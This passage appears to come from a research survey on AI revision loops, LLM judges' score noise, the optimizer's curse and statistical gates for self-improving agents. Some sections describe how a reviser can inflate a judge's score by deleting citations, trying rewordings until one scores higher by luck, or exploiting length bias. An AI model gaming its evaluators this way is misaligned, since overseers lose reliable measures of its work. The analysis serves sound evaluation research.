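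Zhou and colleagues also read more than 100 of the revisions. Some critiques praised wrong answers for being easy to follow, so the reviser left the mistakes in place. Others objected to minor style points in correct answers, leading to needless revisions that sometimes made the answers wrong. When the judges chose from all the versions written by Llama 3.1 8B, they picked the unrevised first answer more often than any other.

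The judges in those tests date from 2024 and have between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Newer ones can do better. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025), FARE-20B was the only judge tested on JETTS that improved on the default answer for every model and dataset. But beating the default answer is the easier of the two standards that Zhou and colleagues set for revision.

*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen more recent open models. Each model had up to ten attempts at a problem, stopping once a program confirmed a right answer. Between attempts, the model received no critique, its own critique, or one from another model. The table gives the average share of problems solved.

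| Test | No critique | Own critique | Best outside critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 43.9% | 48.6% | 60.5% |
| Competitive programming | 52.8% | 57.0% | 68.7% |
| Linguistic puzzles | 12.0% | 12.6% | 21.6% |
| Visual puzzles | 18.2% | 26.9% | 33.2% |

A model's own critique usually added much less than the best outside one. The last column somewhat overstates the benefit of outside critique, because it uses whichever critic worked best for each model, which a user would not know in advance. The comparison also leaves out the harm that critiques can do to right answers, because every run ended at the first right answer. Gains varied more with the model doing the revision than with the critic.

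### How much do models gain from knowing what to fix?

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the difficulty comes from finding the faults in *REFINEBENCH*. They gave 34 models 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist averaging about ten questions, and an answer passed only if GPT-4.1 judged that it satisfied every item. The models had up to five turns, including the first answer.

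Without help, the models' pass rates changed by −2.5 to +2.6 percentage points. Lee and colleagues also tried telling the models which items their last answer had failed, and tried giving two of the models the full checklist without marking the failures.

| Model | First answer | Revised without help | Revised with the full checklist | Told which items failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |
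| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | not reported | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | not reported | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |

The fourth column shows that, for both models tested, knowing the criteria closed about two thirds of the gap between revising without help and knowing exactly which items had failed. Much of the problem was therefore that the models did not know what the marker wanted. Some of that is a failure to notice what a good answer needs, but some may be the fault of the test. Although experts with doctorates judged 96.1% of a sample of checklist items appropriate, even appropriate items can be hard to guess.

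The gains with feedback also came on the items the models had been told about. When Lee and colleagues revealed only half of each checklist, models fixed the faults they knew about but still struggled with the others. We should therefore not expect a critique that identifies some of a draft's faults to help the reviser find the rest.

The newest models rarely fail to carry out explicit instructions. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on requirements such as an exact word count, obligatory words or a fixed number of sentences. After each draft, a program listed every violation, and the model had up to eight revisions to remove them all. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, and the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, in 17.4%. Failed runs often returned to earlier drafts, so a weak reviser can cycle even with perfect feedback.

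Longer tasks can be difficult even when the feedback is detailed. In *CCTU* (2026), which tests whether models obey constraints while using software tools, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of the errors reported to it, and every other model corrected less than 60%.

### Which improvements are easiest to recognise?

Improvements are recognised most reliably when a program can check them. A program can check a word count, a forbidden word or a formal proof exactly, and its verdict stays just as accurate when the drafts are close. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that models also keep some ability to correct themselves without outside help on explicit constraints of this kind. Reviewer models are next most reliable on plain factual errors. The judge in the user-feedback study nearly always detected a wrong name or number in an otherwise identical answer, but a reviewer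 cannot detect such an error if it lacks the correct fact.

Reviewer models are reliable on code only if the loop runs it. In JETTS, judges that read programs without running them usually chose worse ones than the model's default answer, and larger judges were no better at this. The judges did better on mathematics and seemed to do best on instruction following, but that last result came entirely from AlpacaEval, where another language model scores the answers. On IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow the instructions, the judges did not help. Their success on AlpacaEval may partly reflect preferences they share with the scoring model.

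For qualities such as readability, a reviewer may recognise the direction of a change but misjudge its size. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared a model judge's scores with a human's for code that software had reconstructed from compiled programs, before and after a language model tidied it. Both preferred the tidied version in at least 18 of 20 pairs, but the judge's scores rose 2.8 times as much as the human's. There was only one human rater, so it is unclear whose scores were more accurate. If the human's were, a gate that requires a one-point rise in the judge's score would accept changes that a reader would rate as only about a third of a point better.

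Novelty is harder to judge because it depends on what other people have already written. In a small pilot by Li and Chen, the judge counted an idea's citations against its originality because they revealed similar earlier work. A bolder idea that cited nothing got more credit. A reviser could therefore raise its score with such a judge by deleting references.

Significance may be the hardest quality to test, because even experts disagree about it. Li and Chen cite a study by Si and colleagues in which experts' rankings of research ideas agreed only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Reviewers of complete papers at two machine-learning conferences agreed 66.0% and 71.9% of the time. Whether a reviewer model agrees with one expert is therefore only weak evidence of whether it judged an idea correctly.

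## What does noise in the reviewer's scores do to the rule?

A reviewer can give different scores to the same text. To measure how often this happens, *Review Arcade* ran a revision loop alongside a control without revision. It used 984 papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for several language-processing conferences. About a third of the papers had been rejected. In the loop, Qwen3.6-35B reviewed each paper, gave it an overall score from 1 to 5 in half-point steps, and edited it in response to the review, repeating this cycle ten times. In the control, the same model scored the unedited paper ten times.

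The team tried three editing prompts. One allowed only cosmetic changes, one neither forbade nor encouraged deeper changes, and one allowed anything, including invented results.

| Editing | Score rose | Unchanged | Score fell | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 27.1% | 44.7% | 28.2% | −0.03 |
| Deeper changes neither forbidden nor encouraged | 30.6% | 44.1% | 25.3% | 0.07 |
| Anything allowed | 35.6% | 35.9% | 28.5% | 0.10 |
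| Cosmetic only | 36.0% | 41.7% | 22.4% | 0.20 |

Cohen's d measures the average change in units of standard deviation, and 0.2 conventionally counts as small. Across all the papers, only the cosmetic edits met the study's threshold for significance (p < 0.001). Their effect was larger on the rejected papers (d = 0.32).

Scores rose for 36% of papers after cosmetic editing and for 27% with no editing, so the unedited control is the right baseline for any claimed gain. Compared with the control, cosmetic editing did shift the scores, producing about 9 percentage points more rises and 6 points fewer falls.

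A control matters even more when the loop's own reviewer picks low-scoring drafts to revise, since their scores tend to rise on a second reading even without revision. *Review Arcade* largely avoided this problem because its rejected papers had been turned down by human committees, not by Qwen. On rescoring, 26% of those papers scored higher and 29% scored lower.

The loop had no score gate, so a paper whose score had fallen still went into the next round. A separate model call could block an edit, but it checked only that the edit was of a permitted type and that the passage to be replaced matched the paper. In the control, a gate that required the last score to be higher than the first would have accepted 27% of unchanged papers, and one that also accepted ties would have accepted 72%.

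The team also had four open models review each paper three times with each of five prompts. On average, the three scores were not all the same for 40.5% of papers, and they spread over more than half a point for 22.1%. For Qwen with the prompt used in the loop, the scores differed for 79.1% of papers, though usually by only half a point. Statistics over the whole collection showed little of this instability. For example, a model's correlation with human scores varied by only about 0.02 between runs.

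Changing the prompt affected these averages more than repeating the run did, and no prompt was best for every model. Agreement with human reviewers was also weak. The most accurate combination of model and prompt missed the average human score by 0.65 points, barely better than guessing 2.5 for every paper (0.68). Qwen's scores had a correlation of 0.28 with human scores, compared with 0.26 between human reviewers, but each model score was matched to the closest human review of the paper, which inflates the model's correlation.

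### How often does a worse draft pass?

Suppose that the noise in each score is independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation s. The variances add, so the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2·s. If the candidate's true quality differs from the incumbent's by δ, a strict gate accepts it with probability

P(accept) = Φ(δ / (√2·s))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A candidate that is worse by 0.5s therefore passes 36% of the time, since Φ(−0.354) = 0.36. One that is worse by s passes 24% of the time, and one that is worse by 2s, 8%. A candidate of equal quality passes half the time. The rate in the *Review Arcade* control was lower because half-point steps produce many ties, which a strict gate rejects.

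False acceptances also look convincing in the loop's records. The candidate that is worse than the incumbent by 0.5s passes only when noise reverses their ranking, and its score is then higher than the incumbent's by an average of 0.96s.

The share of acceptances that are false depends on what the reviser proposes. Suppose 80% of candidates lower quality by 0.5s and 20% raise it by the same amount. The gate accepts 36% of the first group and 64% of the second, so 69% of the accepted candidates lower quality. True quality falls by an average of 0.08s per round, even though every accepted candidate scored higher than the draft it replaced.

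Harmful proposals can be this common. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied loops in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions. Hu and Tang also scored the versions on 600 questions not used for selection. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites helped, depending on the model and task.

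In tests of single decisions on 16 fresh questions, 58% of the accepted rewrites were harmful, and the average decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 percentage points. A program marked the answers, so the noise in these experiments came from the choice of test questions. A reviewer model's noise comes from a different source, but it affects a gate in the same way.

Noise also means that a strict gate can no longer guarantee that drafts never get worse. *Closed-Loop Generative Selection* (Fackeldey and Schütte, 2026) analyses loops that propose molecules for new drugs and keep the best ones. With exact scores, the quality of the best molecule never falls. With noisy scores, the loop has to measure each candidate repeatedly, and even then progress is only highly probable, not certain. The number of measurements grows with σ²/Δ², where σ² is the variance of the noise and Δ is the gap to be detected.

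If the gate averages k scores of each draft, the standard deviation of the difference falls to s·√(2/k). The gate needs six scores of each draft to keep the chance of accepting a draft that is worse by s to 5%, and 22 if the draft is worse by 0.5s. Sequential tests such as PACE can reduce the number of scores needed by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

### The optimizer's curse

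Noise also inflates the winning draft's score. Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* for business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, because the highest estimate is likely to be one that noise has raised.

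Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures for options of equal value:

| Number of options | Average inflation of the highest estimate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56s |
| 3 | 0.85s |
| 4 | 1.03s |
| 10 | 1.54s |

Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that the average inflation can't be negative. The winner scores at least as high as the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. The winner's error, meaning its score minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's. The best option's error averages zero, so the winner's must average zero or more.

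The effect shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) changes the average inflation for three options with evenly spaced values, a gap of s apart, from 0.22s to 0.54s. The figures for options of equal value did not change. Errors that the options share reduce the effect, because an error that raises every score equally does not favour any option.

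A gate that stores scores selects this way over time, since the incumbent always holds the highest score so far. If a first draft and nine revisions are all equally good, the final incumbent's score will be too high by 1.54s on average, and the log will show a series of apparent improvements. Later rounds come close to this case because the drafts differ less and less in quality.

Hu and Tang measured the inflation in complete runs of up to 20 rounds. With 16 test questions, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 percentage points above its accuracy on the 600 held-out questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. When the loop started from an already competent instruction, little real progress was possible. With 16 questions, its scores rose by 14.8 and 11.7 points on two classification tasks, while the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With GEPA, a widely used program for improving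 prompts, scores rose by 25 points on both tasks from a strong start, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

A fresh measurement removes the bias from the reported gain, even if the loop still decides using inflated scores. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions, which reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That is still about as large as the average real gain in those runs, 6.2 points.

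### When a lucky score blocks improvement

The next table compares two gates to show how much an inflated stored score affects later candidates. One gate scores both drafts afresh. The other compares the candidate's score with the highest of ten stored scores, all from drafts of equal quality. The figures again assume normal noise.

| True change in quality | Accepted with two fresh scores | Accepted against the highest of ten |
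|---|---|---|
| −1s | 24% | 1% |
| −0.5s | 36% | 4% |
| 0 | 50% | 9% |
| +0.5s | 64% | 19% |
| +1s | 76% | 32% |
| +2s | 92% | 66% |

The gate now rejects a real improvement of s about two times in three, and a loop that stops at its first rejection would usually end there. But the lucky stored score reduces the acceptance of harmful changes by a larger factor. For changes of s in either direction, the ratio of good to bad acceptances, h/f, rises from about 3 to about 25. The gate has gone from lenient to strict, so it accepts fewer harmful changes but progress is much slower.

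Hu and Tang looked for this effect, which they call lock-in, in runs with 256 test questions. In the first round, 61% of rewrites scored higher than the incumbent. In rounds 11 to 20, only 1.7% did, although 16% were better on the held-out questions. An inflated score could have blocked those rewrites, but most of the apparent improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, about the margin of error of the held-out test. Only 2.3% of the late rewrites were better by more than that, so the loop may have missed very little.

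### Should the loop score the incumbent again?

Researchers have studied this choice for years in evolutionary algorithms, which improve a solution through random changes and selection. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) calls the options single-evaluation, which stores the first score, and re-evaluation, which takes a new one for every comparison. Re-evaluation requires an extra score per round. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) gives the usual argument for it, which is that one lucky score, if stored, can leave the search stuck for a long time because every new solution seems worse.

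*Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2024) reports the opposite on LeadingOnes, a standard test problem. The solution is a string of ones and zeros, scored by the number of ones before the first zero. In each round, the algorithm flips a few random bits and keeps the new string if its score is at least as high as the old one's. Noise sometimes flips bits just before scoring, so the algorithm receives the score of a slightly different string.

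With stored scores, the algorithm can provably cope with a constant rate of noise however long the string is. With re-evaluation, the tolerable rate is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the length. Experiments on strings of 512 bits used stronger noise than the proof covers, flipping an average of one bit per scoring. The algorithm with stored scores still found the optimum in all 128 runs. With re-evaluation, the best strings reached on average less than 10% of the maximum score.

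Antipov and Doerr attribute the difference to the mistakes each version can make. A stored score that is too high does limited damage if a solution whose true score is that high is only a small change away, because the search then finds that solution and corrects the error. Re-evaluation adds another kind of mistake. An unlucky new score can make a good incumbent look bad, and the algorithm then accepts something worse. This happens often near the optimum, where most random changes make a solution worse.

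The explanation assumes that changes to the solution affect the score more than the noise does. That may be true early in a revision loop, when the reviser can still fix large faults. Later, the reviser may be unable to produce a draft that deserves the lucky score, and the loop will keep the draft it has. LeadingOnes is also a very simple problem, and storing scores doesn't always work better than re-evaluating. Antipov and Doerr cite earlier proofs that an ant-colony algorithm for finding shortest paths fails without re-evaluation and works well with it.

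Hu and Tang tried something similar with language models. On one task, they compared a loop that used the same 64 questions throughout with one that drew new questions every round. Over three runs each, the loop with new questions accepted 33 rewrites, of which 39% were harmful, while the other accepted 16, of which 25% were harmful. The final gain in accuracy was 14.4 points with new questions and 21.3 with the same questions. This agrees with Antipov and Doerr, but three runs are few, and the loop with new questions also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from.

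Keeping several drafts can also help. In simulations of an evolutionary search, *Runtime Analysis of the (μ + 1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (2026) found that strong noise slowed small populations by several orders of magnitude but slowed larger ones much less. The best population size increased with the noise.

### How much do judges vary between runs?

These calculations depend on s, which differs greatly between judges and tasks. Yagubyan had two OpenAI judges compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on that task. The instability was concentrated in a minority of tasks, and 28% of all tasks had rates above 20%. At a rate of 20%, two verdicts disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), so relying on a single verdict carries considerable risk. The order of the answers was random, so these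 rates include position bias as well as noise.

Yagubyan calculates that an average task needs 11 verdicts for their majority to have a 95% probability of matching the majority of all 50 verdicts from the judge. The least stable tasks need 15. The majority of all 50 may still be wrong.

Noise that is acceptable in a benchmark can be too large for a gate. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector uses of AI, GPT-4o mini scored 200 answers per task ten times each. The uncertainty in the average scores was small enough to separate strong systems from weak ones, but about as large as the typical difference between neighbours in the ranking. Gating is harder because it involves comparing two similar drafts without averaging over 200 answers.

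### Does temperature zero remove the noise?

Setting the judge's temperature to 0 removes much of the variation but usually not all of it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Yagubyan's judges also became more consistent at temperature 0, but not fully consistent.

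*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) measured the spread in a judge's scores. The judge scored 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of an answer's five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The average scores ranked the answers equally well at every temperature, but the answers came from three widely separated levels of sycophancy, which made them easy to rank.

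The noise that remains at temperature 0 varies by model. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models each mark the same 15 Thai bar-exam answers three times. Agreement between the runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement), was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) lists batching and the routing of requests between different parts of a model among the causes of this variation. Batching means that providers process many users' requests together, and the mix of requests can slightly change the calculation.

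The same physics study found that temperature hardly affected DeepSeek-V3.2's average error in marking structured questions. This is reassuring for an exam board that wants a reliable average, but individual marks may still have changed, because errors in opposite directions can leave the average error unchanged.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested 11 judges on essays and traced between 38% and 100% of the variation in repeated scores to the temperature setting of 0.7. Lowering the temperature to 0 made the scores more repeatable, though only one judge was fully deterministic. The judges' average severity shifted by at most 9 points on a 1,000-point scale, so their biases remained.

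Running the judge at temperature 0 can hide noise from the loop. If the judge always gives the same text the same score, asking again doesn't show how large the error in that score is, and averaging the answers can't reduce it. A slight rewording of the draft may still produce a different error. Yagubyan found that rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning reversed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. If judges are similarly sensitive to the wording of a draft, a reviser that offers enough rewordings will eventually find one that scores higher by luck.

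## Which statistical tests reduce false acceptances?

Scoring each draft several times and comparing the averages reduces false acceptances. With one score per draft, a strict gate accepts a candidate that is worse by half a standard deviation of the scoring noise 36% of the time. With nine independent scores per draft, that falls to 14%, but each round needs 18 reviewer calls instead of two.

Averaging does nothing about candidates of equal quality, which still pass half the time. A margin reduces those acceptances too. If the gate averages k scores per draft and requires a rise of at least m, it accepts a true change of δ with probability

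P(accept) = Φ((δ − m) / (s·√(2/k)))

| True change in quality | One score | Nine scores | One score, margin 1.5s | Nine scores, margin 0.5s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5s | 36% | 14% | 8% | 2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 14% | 14% |
| +0.5s | 64% | 86% | 24% | 50% |
| +1s | 76% | 98% | 36% | 86% |

A margin on single scores requires no extra calls, but here it makes the gate miss three out of four gains of 0.5s. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the reviser proposes. In the earlier example, four out of five candidates were harmful, and 69% of the candidates the gate accepted were harmful. The margin alone reduces that share to 57%, averaging alone to 40%, and both together to 12%.

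The margin by which a candidate must outscore the current draft can be set from s, the standard deviation of the reviewer's scores when it scores one draft repeatedly. If each draft is scored once, a margin of about 2.3s limits the acceptance rate for candidates of equal quality to 5%. If nine scores are averaged for each draft, a margin of about 0.8s is enough.

### Counting wins and regressions

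If the text under revision is an agent's standing instructions, the loop can test the current version (the incumbent) and the proposed revision (the candidate) on the same tasks. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) bases its acceptance gate on this comparison, for agents that edit their own skill document, a file of instructions about workflow and tools. A program marks each version right or wrong on every task in a validation set. A win is a task that only the candidate solves, and a regression is one that only the incumbent solves. Tasks that both solve or both fail are ties and don't count.

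The gate accepts the candidate if it meets three conditions:

1. Its wins exceed its regressions multiplied by a penalty λ, which is at least 1.
2. Its wins outnumber its regressions by more than luck would plausibly explain.
3. It breaks no more than a set share of the tasks that the incumbent solved.

The second condition uses an exact binomial test. Suppose λ is 1 and the two versions differ on eight tasks. If neither version is better, each of the eight is like a coin toss. The probability of a result at least as good as five wins to three regressions is 93/256, or about 0.36, while the probability of eight wins to none is 1/256, or about 0.004. A strict gate would accept both candidates because the average score rises in both cases, but a test at the 5% level accepts only the candidate with eight wins.

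A higher penalty λ for regressions also makes the test stricter, because the null hypothesis then assumes a higher probability of a win, λ/(1 + λ). With ten wins and two regressions, p ≈ 0.02 if λ is 1, but p ≈ 0.18 if λ is 2.

Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with a strict gate on the average score, using the same source of edits and budget. They tested four models on five benchmarks (20 settings). The regression rate is the share of already solved tasks that an accepted edit breaks.

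| Benchmark | Regression rate, strict gate | Regression rate, SAGE | Average rise in final score with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath | 27.5–39.4% | 0% | 15.4 points |
| OfficeQA | 38.7–45.6% | 0% | 12.8 points |
| SpreadsheetBench | 13.5–20.2% | 0% | 2.6 points |
| ALFWorld | 2.5–9.6% | 0–5.1% | 6.8 points |
| SearchQA | 2.4–5.9% | 1.3–3.7% | 6.0 points |

SAGE had the lower regression rate in 19 of 20 settings and tied in the other. A gate that rejected everything would have a regression rate of zero, so the final scores matter more. SAGE scored higher in all 20, by an average of 8.7 points. The table only partly supports Wang and colleagues' claim that the benefit grows with the risk of regressions. Regressions fell much further on SpreadsheetBench than on SearchQA, but scores rose less.

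A version without the significance test gained 6.2 of the 8.7 points. Counting wins and regressions alone cannot explain that gain, because the average score rises exactly when wins outnumber regressions. The improvement must come from penalising or capping regressions, which a loop could do without any statistics.

The test requires right-or-wrong results, so it doesn't measure how much better or worse an answer has become. Its error rate also applies to a single comparison, while the loop repeatedly reuses the same validation tasks.

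### A test that can stop early

An ordinary significance test fixes the number of tasks in advance. If a loop checks the result after every task and stops as soon as it looks significant, it will accept too many useless changes. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) avoids this with a betting test. The gate starts with a wealth of 1 and runs the current and candidate versions on one task after another, ignoring ties. It multiplies its wealth by 1.5 after each win for the candidate and by 0.5 after each loss. It accepts the candidate once the wealth reaches 20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

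Eight straight wins are enough (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6), but seven are not (1.5⁷ ≈ 17.1). Five wins and three losses leave the wealth at 0.95, slightly below its starting value. The next table compares PACE with an exact test at the 5% level, where the number of decided tasks is fixed beforehand.

| Losses | Wins needed, fixed test | Wins needed, PACE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 |
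| 3 | 10 | 13 |

The gate needs the extra wins so that it can stop at any time. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, a win is at most as likely as a loss, so one bet multiplies the wealth by at most 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 on average, and the game is at best fair. If the wealth reached 20 with a probability above 1/20, a gambler could stop at that moment and leave with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in such a game. The probability of accepting a useless candidate is therefore at most 5%, whenever the gate stops. This result is known as Ville's inequality.

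With the fixed stake, the wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the decided tasks (ln 2 / ln 3). A candidate that wins 60% of them is an improvement, but PACE will reject it more often than not, even with unlimited tasks. Spreading the initial wealth over several bets with different stakes reduces this problem.

ZayxShawn tested the gate on small Qwen2.5 models that rewrote their own prompts for school mathematics. The gate used 40 questions, and ZayxShawn used 120 others to measure whether each accepted change really helped. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a large, known improvement. The table gives averages over five runs for each model and rule.

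| Model | Rule | Changes accepted per run | No real gain | Harmful | Rise in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | strict | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | 57 points |
| 1.5B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 57 points |
| 3B | strict | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | 54 points |
| 3B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 74 points |

At 3B, the strict gate's results varied so much between runs that the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. A paired test with a fixed number of questions did as well as PACE on errors and accuracy. The benefit of stopping early was that PACE used about 18% fewer evaluations than the strict gate.

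In another experiment, the models sampled their answers at random, and no large improvement was available. The strict gate accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no real gain. For the smallest model, the changes it accepted lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. PACE accepted at most about one change every three runs.

Most of these improvements were either very large or absent, which suits a cautious gate. When ZayxShawn planted a smaller improvement, worth 18 points, PACE gained 14 points and the strict gate gained 18, although 17% of the changes the strict gate accepted were harmful. The evidence comes from one family of small models, with three to five runs per condition. The 5% limit applies to each decision separately, so a run that tests 20 useless candidates, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, has a 64% chance of accepting at least one.

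### Controlling errors over a whole run

Dividing a single error budget among all the tests in a run can limit false acceptances across the whole run. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) does this for systems that modify themselves. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. The statistical version replaces the proof with a statistical test.

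If the total budget is 5%, test number k can receive

αₖ = 0.05 / (k(k + 1))

These shares add up to 5% however many tests there are. The probability that at least one test errs is no greater than the sum of their individual error probabilities, so the chance of any false acceptance in the run is at most 5%. The tests need not be independent, but each must be valid given everything that happened before it, which usually means collecting fresh evidence after choosing the candidate.

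Good candidates become harder to accept as the run goes on, because the first test uses a 2.5% level, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. A betting test like PACE's would have to reach a wealth of 2,200 on the tenth candidate, which takes 19 straight wins instead of eight. Wu and colleagues considered a candidate that wins 55% of its comparisons, with at most 512 comparisons per test. Their test accepts it 28.7% of the time at the 5% level, but only 4.6% of the time at the tenth test's level. Even the best possible test would accept it at most 14.6% of the time at that level, so a better statistic could recover only part of the loss.

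They also give a number of comparisons that is enough to detect a gain of μ with probability 1 − β:

n > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

Detecting a ten-point gain 80% of the time takes about 1,800 comparisons at the 5% significance level and about 3,300 at the stricter level used for the tenth test. Halving the gain quadruples both numbers. A more efficient test may need fewer comparisons, but small gains still require many.

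In a short run on image classifiers, the first candidate beat its parent on 3,941 of 25,000 randomly drawn test images and lost on 954, so the gate accepted it. The second candidate had the best score of its group on the development images, 0.43 points above its parent. But on a fresh draw of 25,000 images it beat its parent on 401 and lost on 405, and the gate rejected it.

In simulations by Wu and colleagues, the benefits of run-level control did not clearly outweigh its drawbacks. With run-level control, false acceptances occurred in at most 0.2% of runs, compared with 3.4% to 4.0% when each test had its own 5% limit. But the final results were worse in all four settings, and nearly all the additional false acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect, which do little harm.

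*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes a gate called TRUST that limits the expected share of accepted changes that are bad. This is a looser requirement than limiting the chance of accepting any bad change. A change counts as bad if it lowers performance by at least a tolerated amount ε.

This makes the tests easier to pass as acceptances accumulate. Suppose the limit is 30% and the run has 30 rounds, so each round may use one percentage point of the limit. The first test has a 1% error level. After four acceptances, a bad fifth acceptance would make up at most 20% of the total, so the next test can have a 5% error level and still use only one percentage point. TRUST also has a language model judge from the history which candidates look promising, and gives those a larger share of the limit. The guarantee holds even if that judgement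 is poor. A further correction requires stronger evidence from validation tasks that the loop has used before, but the user has to assume how large the correction should be.

Gao and colleagues compared the gates with two models on three benchmarks, with five runs of 30 rounds in each setting. These are averages over the six settings:

| Gate | Final gain | Accepted changes without real improvement | Real improvements accepted |
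|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 23.6 points | 45.6% | 50.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine (Hoeffding test) | 2.8 points | 0% | 0.6% |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% | 14.3% |

The Gödel machine's gate accepted three changes across all its runs, and a second version of it accepted none. Nearly half of the changes the strict gate accepted were useless or harmful, yet it finished only 1.2 points behind TRUST and beat it in two of the six settings. It accepted far more of the real improvements than TRUST did, which made up for most of the damage. However, its scores fell by up to 5.0 points on average from an earlier peak, compared with less than 0.1 for TRUST, so TRUST's statistical gate is safer if someone may stop the loop at any round.

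The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. Gao and colleagues set ε to ten points and the limit to 30%, so the guarantee would hold even after any number of nine-point losses.

### One draft instead of many tasks

All these gates compare two sets of instructions on many tasks, and a program or an answer key marks the results. A loop that revises an essay has no such set of tasks. It can only collect several judgements of the same two texts, from checklist items, repeated verdicts or different reviewers, and none of these gives the independent evidence about quality that the tests assume.

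A reviewer's general impression can decide many checklist answers at once. If a reviewer likes a candidate's confident opening and therefore marks the candidate higher on all eight items, it wins eight to none. The binomial test gives p = 0.004, although the eight answers contain no more information than a single answer, which would give p = 0.5. The items are also a fixed list, not a random sample of everything that makes an essay good.

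Correlated errors weaken averaging in the same way. If the errors of any two of k readings have correlation ρ, the average is only as precise as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent readings. With a correlation of 0.5, nine readings are only as precise as 1.8 independent ones. The gate would then have a 32% chance of accepting a candidate that is worse by 0.5s, compared with 14% if the readings were independent. Even unlimited readings would only reduce this to 31%. Different reviewers can share errors too, and *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) proves that adding critics with a common blind spot cannot reduce the error rate below a fixed level.

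Repeated verdicts from one reviewer may be close to independent, but then the test establishes only whether the reviewer tends to prefer the candidate, not whether the candidate is better. Suppose a reviewer is so biased towards longer texts that it picks a longer but worse candidate 80% of the time. A gate that uses a single verdict accepts this candidate with a probability of 80%. Given enough verdicts, PACE's betting test is almost certain to accept it, after about 17 verdicts on average. The test correctly detects the reviewer's preference, but it makes a false acceptance more likely than a single verdict would.

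*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) found that checking each step of a proof separately caught flaws that repeated baseline checks missed. The study ran several checking procedures three times each on 21 proofs, ten of them invalid. The baseline procedures failed to detect the planted flaws across the trials, while the step-by-step procedure found the flaw in all ten invalid proofs and approved eight of the 11 valid ones.

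Some properties of a single text do allow a valid test. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses reviews in which each passed check adds evidence until the total reaches a threshold. A check counts only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim. The paper's example is a conference schedule that is claimed to have no conflicts. If someone checks one of its J requirements at random, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/J, however persuasively a model defends it. A model can serve as the checker only if its chance of passing a false claim has a known upper limit.

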